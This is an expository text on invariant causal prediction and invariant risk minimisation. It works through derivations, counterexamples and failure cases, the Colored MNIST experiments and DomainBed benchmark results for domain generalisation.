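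ICP can miss causes even when interventions are well placed, because effects can cancel. In an example from Peters and colleagues, with the variables renamed, Y = A + B + noise and B = −A + noise, so A's direct influence on Y cancels its influence through B. One experiment sets A to 0 and another sets B to 0. If the noise in A and B has the same distribution, Y has the same distribution in both experiments and in the original data. The empty set of predictors therefore passes the invariance test, and ICP reports neither A nor B as a cause.

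The guarantee also requires a valid test, which is hard to construct without assuming a linear model. Patel tried two natural test designs that should each have rejected a truly stable set 5% of the time, but one rejected it 49% of the time and the other rejected it every time.

### Why the test cannot run on pixels

With p variables, there are 2ᵖ sets to test. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, which gives about 10²³⁶ sets. For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues selected ten candidate causes for each gene and then considered sets of at most three, which left 176 sets per gene.

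A more efficient search can help, but there are limits. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, even for a linear model with two environments, it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both. This means no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, though particular cases may still be manageable. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) presents an optimisation method that can discard many sets without examining each one, and that certifies how far its answer could be from the best.

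Single pixels are not the causal variables in images, so faster search would not solve the problem. The method also has to learn which functions of the pixels are stable, and Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to do this.

### A regression with one stable answer

Their motivating example has a cause X₁, a target Y and an effect X₂:

- X₁ := noise with variance σ²
- Y := X₁ + noise with variance σ²
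- X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

All the noise is Gaussian with mean zero. In one training environment σ² is 10, and in the other it is 20. One can predict Y by linear regression on X₁, on X₂ or on both:

| Variables used | Coefficients at σ² = 10 | Coefficients at σ² = 20 | Mean squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

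Regressing Y on X₂ alone gives a coefficient of 2σ²/(2σ² + 1), the covariance of X₂ and Y divided by the variance of X₂. Regressing Y on both variables gives coefficients of 1/(σ² + 1) for X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X₂. This regression weights each variable by how precisely it indicates Y. X₂ always differs from Y by noise of variance 1, but X₁ indicates Y less precisely as σ² grows, so weight moves from X₁ to X₂.

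Only the regression on X₁ has the same coefficient in both environments, but it also has by far the largest errors. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives X₁ a weight of 0.0625 and X₂ a weight of 0.9375. If X₂ is then set to one million, the ERM prediction is wrong by more than 900,000, while the regression on X₁ is as accurate as before. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) makes the general point that a model of the true process can have a higher training error than one that relies on spurious correlations.

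Minimising the error in the worst environment still produces a model that relies on X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this method amounts to training on a weighted mixture of the environments, and any mixture of these two gives X₂ a weight between 0.909 and 0.952. Domain adaptation, another common approach, selects features whose distribution is the same in every environment, so it would reject X₁, whose variance doubles between the two.

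ICP also fails here because the noise in Y doubles too, so even the regression on X₁ has a different error variance in each environment. Every set fails the test, and ICP identifies no causes. IRM avoids this by requiring only that the average value of Y for a given value of the feature stay the same. Patel points out that this condition is strictly weaker than ICP's, which applies to the whole distribution of Y.

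### From the IRM objective to a gradient penalty

IRM divides a predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the image into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average error in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w ∈ argmin Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible for these features in each environment separately. In the example, a representation that keeps only X₁ satisfies this with w = 1. One that outputs a constant also satisfies it, because the mean of Y is zero in both environments. But the constant representation gives errors of 20 and 40 instead of 10 and 20, so the objective is lower with X₁.

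This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation with further optimisations inside it. Checking the constraint for one candidate Φ means finding the best classifier in every environment, which is impractical for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty D that measures how far w is from the best classifier in each environment:

Σₑ [Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ D(w, Φ, e)]

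The number λ sets the importance of stability relative to accuracy.

An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and the environment's own best classifier. For least-squares regression, that classifier is

wᵉ = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦY]

This choice works badly. Let the features be X₁ and cX₂, with w = (1, 0), so that the right answer is c = 0. The penalty is zero at c = 0, but at c = 0.01 and σ² = 10, the regression compensates for the tiny second feature with a coefficient of about 91, and the penalty exceeds 8,000. Because training changes c in small steps, it would have to pass through these high-penalty values to reach c = 0.

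Removing the matrix inverse solves the problem. The new penalty is

D = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖²

It is zero exactly when w is the best linear classifier. In the example, it equals c²σ⁴, which falls smoothly to zero as c approaches zero.

There is still a way to cheat. Dividing the features by ten and multiplying w by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the penalty a hundred times smaller. To prevent this, Arjovsky and colleagues fix w and train only Φ, which can adapt to whatever non-zero w they choose. They also prove that a single number is enough in the linear case. A linear predictor v combines some representation with a classifier that is best in all environments if and only if

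v · ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 for every e

This means that slightly rescaling v would not reduce the error in any environment, so the network can output its prediction directly, with w fixed at 1.0.

For squared error, the penalty is now proportional to the squared slope of the error as w moves away from 1.0. The same slope exists for other differentiable losses, including those for classification. This gives the version that researchers run in practice, IRMv1:

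minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.0

In the three-variable example, the slope for a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ is

2[σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b²]

The penalty can be zero at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if b = 0 and a² = a. This leaves the causal predictor, with a = 1, and the useless predictor, with a = 0, which has a larger error. But the penalty's weight, λ, must be large because using X₂ greatly reduces the error. The penalty is also not convex, so the result can depend on where training starts.

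Networks train on small random batches, so squaring the slope from a single batch would inflate the penalty with sampling noise. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the slopes from two independent batches, which gives the right value on average.

The argument for using a single fixed number is complete only for linear predictors. In a nonlinear network, the penalty measures whether rescaling the output would reduce the loss, and a predictor can incur no penalty even though its relation to the target changes between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues leave open how often this happens.

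### When do a few environments stand for all of them?

Stability in the training environments matters only if it continues elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the linear model

Y = γ·Z₁ + ε,  X = S(Z₁, Z₂)

Z₁ contains the latent variables with a stable relation to Y, and Z₂ contains all the others, including effects of Y. The learner observes only X, a linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂, and Z₁ must be recoverable from X. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁, but Z₂ may be correlated with both Z₁ and ε.

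Let d be the number of observed variables and r the rank of Φ, meaning the number of independent features it keeps. The training environments are in "linear general position" of degree r if there are more than d − r + d/r of them and if, for every non-zero vector x, the vectors

E[XᵉXᵉᵀ]x − E[Xᵉεᵉ],

one for each environment, span more than d − r dimensions. Under this condition, if a representation of rank r gives an invariant predictor in the training environments, that predictor is invariant in all environments.

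To see why, let x be the difference between the learned predictor and the correct one. If w is the best classifier in every environment, Φ must map each of the vectors above to zero. But Φ has rank r, so it maps only d − r dimensions to zero, and the vectors span more than that unless x is zero. The learned predictor must therefore be the correct one.

With 100 observed variables, the theorem requires 200 environments for a representation of rank 1, 101 for rank 10 and 53 for rank 50. Few image collections come from so many labelled sources. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, given enough environments, the matrices E[XᵉXᵉᵀ] that violate the other half of the condition have measure zero. As with the Causal Coarsening Theorem, such exceptions can still be common in practice. For example, two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them is not useful.

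The theorem's number of environments is sufficient but often more than necessary. The three-variable example needs only two environments, though the formula requires four. Arjovsky and colleagues also ran a larger simulation with ten causes, ten effects and three environments, where the formula requires at least 13 environments for a representation of rank 10. IRM estimated the coefficients more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight variations they tried.

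No corresponding theorem covers the nonlinear representations that images require. Arjovsky and colleagues report that they could not find a nonlinear version of general position that provably holds almost everywhere. Their evidence for images comes from an experiment.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues made a two-class task from MNIST. They gave digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25. They coloured images red for a final label of 1 and green for 0, but reversed the colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

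As in the regression example, the digit's shape is the cause of the label and the colour is its effect. Shape predicts the final label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Colour predicts it correctly 85% of the time on average in training but only 10% of the time at test.

The IRMv1 penalty can detect the problem because colour is not equally reliable in the two training environments. A red digit has about an 80% chance of label 1 in one and a 90% chance in the other. A classifier that uses colour alone would predict 85% on the pooled data, which is too confident for one environment and not confident enough for the other. With the usual classification loss, the two slopes are 0.087 and −0.087. They cancel in the pooled error, so ERM does not correct them, but their squares add up in the penalty. A classifier based on shape can assign 75% in both environments, which makes both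 slopes zero.

The table gives the average accuracy over ten training runs for the three trained models:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible use of shape alone | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mainly on colour. Its training accuracy was higher than the 85% achievable from colour alone, so it probably also memorised some of the training labels. IRM's accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher at test. Its test accuracy was about six points below that of the greyscale model, which had no colour information. IRM's predictions were not perfectly stable, especially when its confidence was very high.

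*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison while testing a version of IRM based on game theory. ERM's accuracy was 84.9% in training and 10.5% at test, while IRM's was 59.3% and 62.8%. IRM again did much better at test, but its test accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.6 points across ten runs, compared with 2.5 in the original experiment.

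In this experiment, IRM learned to rely less on a feature that was helpful in both training environments, using only the difference in how often it agreed with the label (80% versus 90%). But Arjovsky and colleagues had built the data to satisfy IRM's assumptions. They also kept the mix of digits and labels the same in every environment, and they acknowledge that methods which match the distribution of features within each class could therefore, in principle, have done equally well.

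### What the environments must provide

Both ICP and IRM require knowing which environment each example came from. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) treats this as the main limitation of IRM and related methods, since it is often unclear in advance how to divide the data. Researchers can sometimes split a single dataset into environments, provided the variable they split on is not an effect of the target. Peters and colleagues split 4,739 American school pupils by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college, which was determined before any of them earned a degree. ICP then returned two variables as causes of earning a degree, the pupil's test score and whether the father had a college degree. Splitting the three-variable example by X₂ would be a mistake because Y tends to be high for any given X₁ when X₂ is high, so even the regression on X₁ would change between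 environments. Merging environments is safer because it preserves ICP's guarantee and only reduces the number of causes it can find.

The mechanism that produces the target must also stay the same across environments, although IRM only requires its average outcome to stay the same. If annotators in one country follow different guidelines, the relation between shape and label changes along with the background. ICP will then usually reject every candidate set and return no features. IRM training always produces a network, so the violation is not apparent from getting a result.

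IRM and ICP also behave differently when the training environments vary too little. If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training environments of Colored MNIST, it would be as stable as shape, and IRM would keep it because it reduces the error. Zhang and colleagues warn that without enough variation, IRM and several later methods may select variables that are not causes, whereas ICP can still control how often it falsely reports a variable as a cause. The environments must also overlap. If one country has no pictures of cows on sand, we cannot tell from its data whether such cows get the same label there as elsewhere.

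ICP still works when Y has hidden causes, provided they are unrelated to the observed direct causes and stay the same in every environment, because they then act as part of the noise. A hidden variable that affects both Y and one of its observed causes is a greater problem, because the regression coefficient then combines the hidden variable's influence with that of the observed cause. Peters and colleagues extend ICP to this case for environments that do not affect the hidden variable. The extended test checks whether some choice of coefficients γ gives Y − γ·X the same distribution in every environment. ICP's guarantee still holds, but ordinary regression can no longer find the coefficients, and the computation needed for a brute-force search grows exponentially with the number of variables.

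*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes backShift, an alternative that takes less computation and applies to linear systems in which the environments only add shifts to the variables. A constant confounder contributes equally to the covariances in every environment, so subtracting one environment's covariances from another's removes its contribution.

IRM's linear theorem allows a confounder between Z₂ and the target but not between Z₁ and the target. In Colored MNIST, colour is correlated with the random label flips, which the theorem allows. But if some writers shaped their digits differently and also had their labels flipped more often, the writer would confound shape and label, and the relation between shape and label would change with the mix of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues included hidden confounders of this kind in half of their simulated settings. IRM still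 recovered the causal coefficients more accurately than ERM or ICP, although the theorem does not cover those settings.

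## When does invariance fail to pick out causes?

The theorem behind invariant risk minimisation (IRM) covers linear models with many environments. Outside those conditions, IRM can keep features that are not causes, even with unlimited data from each environment. A feature that is stable in every environment may also be an effect of the target.

### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model with two kinds of latent features. Stable features have the same relation to the label everywhere, and environmental features have a relation that changes. Given a label y of 1 or −1, both kinds are Gaussian:

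- stable features have mean y·μ and variance σ²
- environmental features have mean y·μₑ and variance σₑ² in environment e

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Let y be 1 for cows and −1 for camels, and let G be the greenness of the ground and F the amount of fencing. These two environmental features are independent given the animal, each with variance 1. In one country G averages 2y and F averages y, and in another G averages y and F averages 2y. Neither feature is stable on its own, but G + F averages 3y in both countries. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a cow are 3(G + F) in both.

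A classifier that uses only G + F therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, and it is right 98% of the time in both training countries. If the animal's shape is a stable feature with mean y and variance 1, a classifier that uses only shape is right 84% of the time, so the background classifier scores better. In a country where both correlations reverse, however, the background classifier is right only 2% of the time. Training data from a third country where G and F both average y would expose the problem, because no fixed weighting of G and F has the same relation to the label in all three countries.

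In general, each environment adds one equation that the weights must satisfy. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if the number of environments, E, exceeds the number of environmental features, d, IRM's best linear solution uses only the stable features, apart from degenerate cases. If E ≤ d and the environmental means are linearly independent, some solution depends on d + 1 − E dimensions of the environmental features and has a lower error than the best stable predictor. With five environments and 100 environmental features, that is 96 dimensions.

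This threshold is sharper than the sufficient number of environments that Arjovsky and colleagues gave. With ten stable and ten environmental features, 11 environments are enough in the Gaussian model and ten are not, whereas their formula gives 13.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They assume that there are finitely many possible images and labels, and that their probabilities are analytic functions of the environment's conditions, meaning that their behavior over any small range determines the rest. Under these assumptions, almost any two environments are enough to identify every predictor that is invariant across all environments. The proof relies on the fact that a predictor can group the images in only finitely many ways, and a grouping that is not invariant across all environments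 can appear invariant only in exceptional pairs of them.

There are finitely many digital images, so this result formally covers them. But near-ties are the practical problem, as with the Causal Coarsening Theorem. If a camera recorded G and F in small steps, some weighting of the two would still match almost exactly in any two countries, and detecting the difference would take a huge sample.

The analytic condition is also essential. Kamath and colleagues construct a continuous range of environments in which only the reliability of colour changes over the first quarter, and only the reliability of shape changes over the rest. Somebody who trained on every environment in the first quarter could not tell that the reliability of shape changes later.

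### Networks that are stable only near the training data

With neural networks, adding environments no longer removes unwanted solutions one dimension at a time. Rosenfeld and colleagues show this by constructing a representation that looks stable during training:

1. In the space of environmental features, draw a ball around the centre of each training cluster, with one cluster for each label in each environment. Make the balls large enough to contain almost all the training images.
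2. For an image inside a ball, output only the stable features.
3. For an image outside every ball, output the stable and the environmental features.
4. Apply the classifier that ordinary training (ERM) would learn from all the features.

On almost all the training data, this network gives the same answers as the best stable predictor. With 100 environmental features and balls whose radius is 1.4 times the typical distance of an image from its cluster's centre, at most about four training images in a million fall outside the balls. The penalty that IRM uses in practice shrinks with the square of that fraction. On the few images outside the balls, the network has a lower error than the stable predictor, so the network can become the preferred solution.

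When a new environment's backgrounds are far enough from all the training clusters, the network almost always makes the same prediction as ERM. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, the network is wrong on about 97% of images. The theorem establishes that such a network exists and that the training objective barely penalises it, but not whether gradient descent would find it.

One reply is to require the environments to overlap. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets a representation memorise them. They also cite Ahuja and others, who argue that IRM can beat ERM only when the environments overlap substantially.

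Rosenfeld and colleagues object that if the training data covered the whole space of environments, ERM would do just as well as IRM. Colored MNIST may be a middle case, since every combination of digit and colour occurs in both training environments, yet ERM fails when the proportions reverse at test time. IRM may work in such cases because the training data include images like every test image. For photographs, this would require every country's images to include at least some cows on sand.

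### Recovering the latent variables first

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, whose hypothesis about common causes came up earlier, offers a different reply. Its method, iCaRL, works in three stages:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to recover the latent variables. The label and the environment serve as additional inputs.
2. Find the direct causes of the target by testing pairs of latent variables. Two causes become more dependent once the target is known. If either of two faults can stop a car, for example, ruling out one fault in a stopped car makes the other more likely.
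3. Train a classifier on the direct causes alone.

The guarantee for new environments now covers nonlinear models, but it needs several further assumptions. There must be no hidden confounders among the latent variables, the target, the image and the environment. The mixing function must be the same in every environment and must map different values of the latent variables to different images. Given the target and environment, the latent variables must follow a distribution from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian.

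The theorem also requires more combinations of label and environment than there are statistics describing that distribution, and each latent variable has at least two such statistics. The method still needs many environments. Ten latent variables require at least 21 combinations, which means at least 11 environments in a two-class problem.

In a simulated test of iCaRL, the target Y equalled its only cause, X₁, which had variance 1, and X₂ was Y plus noise. A random neural network turned X₁ and X₂ into ten observed numbers. The noise level in X₂ was 0.2 or 2 in training and 100 at test. The mean squared test error was 221 for ERM, 150 for IRM and 28 for iCaRL.

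*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* presents this as a clear gain, but always predicting zero would give an error of about 1. When the observed numbers were a linear function of X₁ and X₂, ERM and IRM had almost no test error, whereas iCaRL's was 1.01. Replacing iCaRL's first stage with a standard autoencoder raised the test error from 28 to 1,175, which supports the idea that recovering the latent variables helps, but these results do not show that the method predicts well in new environments.

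### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

IRMv1's penalty only checks whether rescaling the output would reduce the error. To show how much this can miss, Kamath and colleagues reduce each Colored MNIST image to two bits. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ stands for shape and differs from Y with probability α, and X₂ stands for colour and differs from Y with probability β. The training environments have (α, β) = (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), and the test environment has (0.1, 0.9). The loss is half the squared error.

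IRM learns 0.8X₁, which is the average value of Y given X₁ in every environment. Now consider the linear relaxation, which is IRMv1 with an infinitely large penalty. For a predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, it requires

w₁² + w₂² + 1.6b·w₁w₂ = 0.8w₁ + b·w₂

where b = 1 − 2β is the correlation between colour and label, 0.6 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other. Both environments can satisfy this only if the terms containing b balance, so 1.6w₁w₂ = w₂. One possibility is w₂ = 0, which leads to IRM's predictor or to zero. The other is w₁ = 0.625, and the remaining terms then give w₂ = ±0.331. Since b has dropped out, these additional solutions satisfy the relaxation for every value of β, and no number of further environments of this kind can exclude them.

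| Predictor | Output at X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 | Output at X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1 | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but the predictor they list gives 0.30. The relaxation does worse than ERM by either figure, and it relies more heavily on colour.

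The relaxation accepts this predictor because its errors cancel. When X₁ and X₂ are both 1, the average label is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other, so the predictor's output of 0.96 is slightly too high in both. When X₁ is 1 and X₂ is −1, the averages are 0.38 and 0.50, so its output of 0.29 is too low in both. Multiplying all the outputs by one number cannot correct both errors. IRM's full constraint allows a separate correction for each output, and the best corrections differ between the environments, so IRM rejects the predictor.

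The additional solutions exist only if α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854, so the stable feature must be either a very good predictor of the label or reliably wrong. Colored MNIST has α = 0.25, which is outside both ranges. For the usual classification loss, the lower limit drops to about 0.077. All three predictors in the table have the same sign as X₁, so they classify equally well and differ only in confidence.

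Kamath and colleagues then trained networks on coloured digits with 100 random settings. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM at test with the original Colored MNIST probabilities, but the two methods performed about the same with the probabilities from the two-bit example. The predicted disadvantage of IRMv1 became more visible when the network processed shape and colour separately, as the theory assumes. The failure therefore also occurs in real training, though in a weaker form.

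### Equal errors, games and compression

Risk extrapolation (V-REx), which Krueger and others proposed in 2020, penalises differences between the errors in different environments:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ + λ Var(R¹, R², …)

This fixes the two-bit example. IRM's predictor has a loss of 0.18 in both training environments, but the relaxation's predictor has losses of 0.15 and 0.17. If λ is large enough, the best weighted sum of the two bits is 0.8X₁.

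This advantage of V-REx depends on the assumption that the stable predictor is equally accurate in every environment. The three-variable regression used to motivate IRM violates that assumption, because predicting Y from its cause X₁ gives errors of 10 and 20 in the two environments. Predicting that Y equals its effect X₂ gives an error of 1 in both. This is the only linear predictor with equal errors, so with a large λ, V-REx would use the effect rather than the cause.

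*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) generalises earlier results by giving conditions under which equal errors identify the causal predictor in a linear model. The conditions do not extend to a nonlinear representation of images. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the failures they describe also affect V-REx and similar methods. In the example with grass and fences, G + F has the same error in both countries, so V-REx does not rule it out.

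The game-theoretic version of IRM that Ahuja and colleagues tested on Colored MNIST gives each environment its own classifier and combines them into one predictor. At a Nash equilibrium, no environment can reduce its error by changing only its own classifier. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* explains that these equilibria correspond to the invariant predictors even when the representation and classifiers are nonlinear. The game-theoretic version therefore avoids the restriction to linear classifiers, but the nonlinear result applies only to the training environments and does not guarantee good predictions in new ones.

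Information-bottleneck versions add a penalty for keeping more information about the image than the prediction needs. They rely on the unwanted features being redundant. For example, if the animal's shape already determines the label, the ground adds nothing and compression favours dropping it. But in the grass-and-fences example, the background is more informative than the shape, so compression alone could discard the shape instead.

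### Finite samples

The failures above would occur even without sampling error, which can cause further failures. Kamath and colleagues consider three two-bit environments with α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Both IRM and its linear relaxation find the shape predictor. When the researchers change each probability by at most 0.005, as random sampling might, the relaxation learns to output zero for every image, because no useful predictor satisfies all three constraints exactly.

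IRMv1 is less fragile because it penalises violations of invariance rather than forbidding them. When the penalty weight λ is small, the altered probabilities make little difference, but as λ grows, the solution suddenly becomes zero. The penalty must be strong enough to discourage the use of colour but not so strong that it responds to noise. Kamath and colleagues suggested increasing λ with the sample size but knew of no principled way to choose it.

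Another remedy is to accept a classifier whose error in each environment is within some small amount ε of the best possible. This assumes that genuine instability is larger than ε. Patel states a similar assumption for sets of measured variables. Every unstable set must differ from stability by some margin, and the estimation error must be small enough that this margin is detectable. In Patel's analysis, this error falls in proportion to n⁻ᵇ, where n is the size of the smallest environment and b is at most 1/2. Halving the error takes four times as much data at b = 1/2 and 16 times as much at b = 1/4.

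### Stable effects of the target

With enough data and environments, a method may find exactly the stable features and still miss the causes. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with binary variables. Y depends on whether an odd number of its ten causes equal 1, but hidden noise flips the result 20% of the time. The same noise affects another variable, W, whose mechanism differs between environments. Z is an effect of Y that copies Y 90% of the time and W otherwise.

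Predicting Y from its causes gives a 20% error in every environment. Adding W as a predictor reveals most of the flips and reduces the error to a few per cent in the two training environments, but raises it to about 50% in the test environment. Predicting Y from Z alone gives an error of at most about 5% in all three environments.

Z does not cause Y, but ignoring it would make the predictions much worse. The same is true of a cow's outline in a photograph.

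Environments can reveal that Z is an effect of Y only if they change how Z arises. An environment that changes a mechanism on the path from Y to an effect is enough to reveal that effect. Patel treats this condition separately from the condition for finding every cause, since either can fail while the other holds. To find every cause, it is enough that some environment shifts each cause separately and that the changes do not cancel. They can cancel if Y levels off as its causes increase, because a large shift in one cause can then hide changes in the others.

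If Z is stable across the environments, the guarantee of invariant causal prediction (ICP) still holds, but invariant risk minimization (IRM) tends to keep Z because using Z lowers the error. Patel's theorem establishes what stability identifies when the variables are already measured, but doesn't cover features that a network has to learn from pixels.

If the aim is prediction, keeping stable effects is often better. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies this in cases where people react to a model. Its example is an insurer whose model uses a car's colour and number of safety features. A driver who adds safety features reduces both the predicted and the actual chance of a claim, but choosing a different colour may reduce only the prediction. A model restricted to the direct causes of claims prevents this kind of manipulation.

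But a model can also safely use effects that nobody can manipulate. Kühne and colleagues define the stable blanket as a set of variables that leaves out any direct effect of the target that people can manipulate, along with everything that effect influences, and keeps as much of the remaining information about the target as possible. They prove that the stable blanket predicts at least as well as the direct causes for two common classes of goals that people might have when they react. They assume that the insurer knows which variables people can change, and their proof does not cover extrapolation beyond the training data.

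Gu and colleagues offer an estimator for linear models with a parameter that gradually moves the solution from the most predictive one towards the causal one.

### Which new environments matter?

Whether to discard an unstable feature depends on where the model will be used. *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) gives a sufficient condition for a stable predictor to have the lowest possible error in the worst environment. The condition is that every environment has a modified version in which the stable feature captures all the information the image contains about the label.

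They illustrate this with a photograph of a dog on grass. A photographer could recreate the wind and lighting in a studio and photograph the dog in front of a green screen, so that only its appearance gives information about the label. If the model may face such pictures, a predictor based on the animal's appearance does best in the worst case. If the model will only see animals in their natural habitats, the background always helps. If some pictures are completely dark, even the animal's appearance has no stable relation to the label.

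Two features can also be equally stable but differ in how useful they are in new environments. Kamath and colleagues construct a pair of features, each with values −1, 0 and 1, for which the average label is always 0.3 times the feature's value. The first feature is 0 in a third of images in every environment. The second is 0 less often in the training environments, so it is more informative there and IRM selects it. In other environments the second feature is almost always 0, so the predictor becomes nearly useless. Horns might behave like this if they are visible in most training pictures of cows but hidden in later ones.

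Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, gives exact thresholds for a two-bit model with a stable feature and a shortcut, meaning an unstable feature that predicts well in training. If the stable feature's correlation with the label is 0.55 and the shortcut's average correlation in training is 0.80, regularised logistic regression follows the shortcut because its correlation is higher. If the shortcut's correlation then falls to −0.30 at test, the classifier is wrong 65% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the stable feature. But if it falls only to 0.70, the classifier is wrong 15% of the time, and using the stable feature instead would raise the error to 22.5%.

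## Do invariant features predict better on new kinds of images?

Researchers usually test invariant prediction by training a model on several environments and measuring its accuracy on another one that they held back. They call this task domain generalisation, where "domain" means environment. A high score shows that the model predicts well in the new environment, but not that its features cause the target, because a model can score just as well by using a stable effect of the target or a background that happens not to change.

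### DomainBed

The best-known comparison is DomainBed, from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). Both had worked on the original invariant risk minimisation (IRM) paper. They built DomainBed because earlier studies had used different networks and tuned them differently, which made their results hard to compare.

The first version runs nine training methods on seven image datasets. The methods include ordinary training (ERM), IRM and several that match feature distributions across environments. Two of the datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, are artificial. Terra Incognita contains the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, and VLCS combines photographs from four collections. In PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, the environments are styles such as photographs and drawings.

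Each method has hyperparameters, which are settings that somebody must fix before training, such as the weight of IRM's penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations for each method and each held-back environment. They then chose among the 20 networks by three different rules:

1. Set aside a fifth of the images from each training environment, and choose the network that is most accurate on them.
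2. Train with one of the training environments left out, measure accuracy on it, and repeat for each training environment. Choose the settings with the best average and retrain on all of the training environments.
3. Choose the network that is most accurate on labelled images from the test environment.

The third rule uses information an engineer would not have, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid benchmark. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over the held-back environments.

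| Dataset | ERM, rule 1 | IRM, rule 1 | ERM, rule 3 | IRM, rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 84.6 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
| Average | 67.0 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

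Under the second rule, the averages are 63.8% for ERM and 62.9% for IRM. None of the nine methods beats ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. IRM's small lead under the third rule comes entirely from Colored MNIST, and on the other six datasets IRM is 1.8 points behind ERM.

ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They attribute this to a larger network (ResNet-50), careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images). Augmentation can remove a spurious feature without comparing environments. For example, training on the same cow in many tints makes green a less useful cue, but researchers must first decide that tint is irrelevant.

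### Why the selection rule changes the Colored MNIST result

The averages for Colored MNIST combine two easy tests with a hard one. In the easy tests, colour usually matches the label in the held-back environment, but the training data include the environment where it usually doesn't. Colour therefore matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled training images, so ERM learns the digit's shape and scores about 73%, close to the 75% achievable from shape alone. The hard test is the original experiment, in which the link between colour and label reverses only at test time. Under the first rule, ERM scores 10.0% on this test and IRM scores 10.1%.

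IRM fails under the first rule because colour predicts the label more accurately than shape does on held-out images from the training environments. If any of the 20 settings makes the penalty too weak to stop a network from relying on colour, the rule will select that network.

The second rule fails for a different reason. There are only two training environments, so leaving one out gives IRM a single environment and nothing to compare it with. In the hard test, a colour-based network still scores 80% or 90% on the environment left out. In the easy tests, the rule penalises colour so heavily that a network which has learned almost nothing looks better. ERM and IRM then score between 46% and 50%, about the same as guessing.

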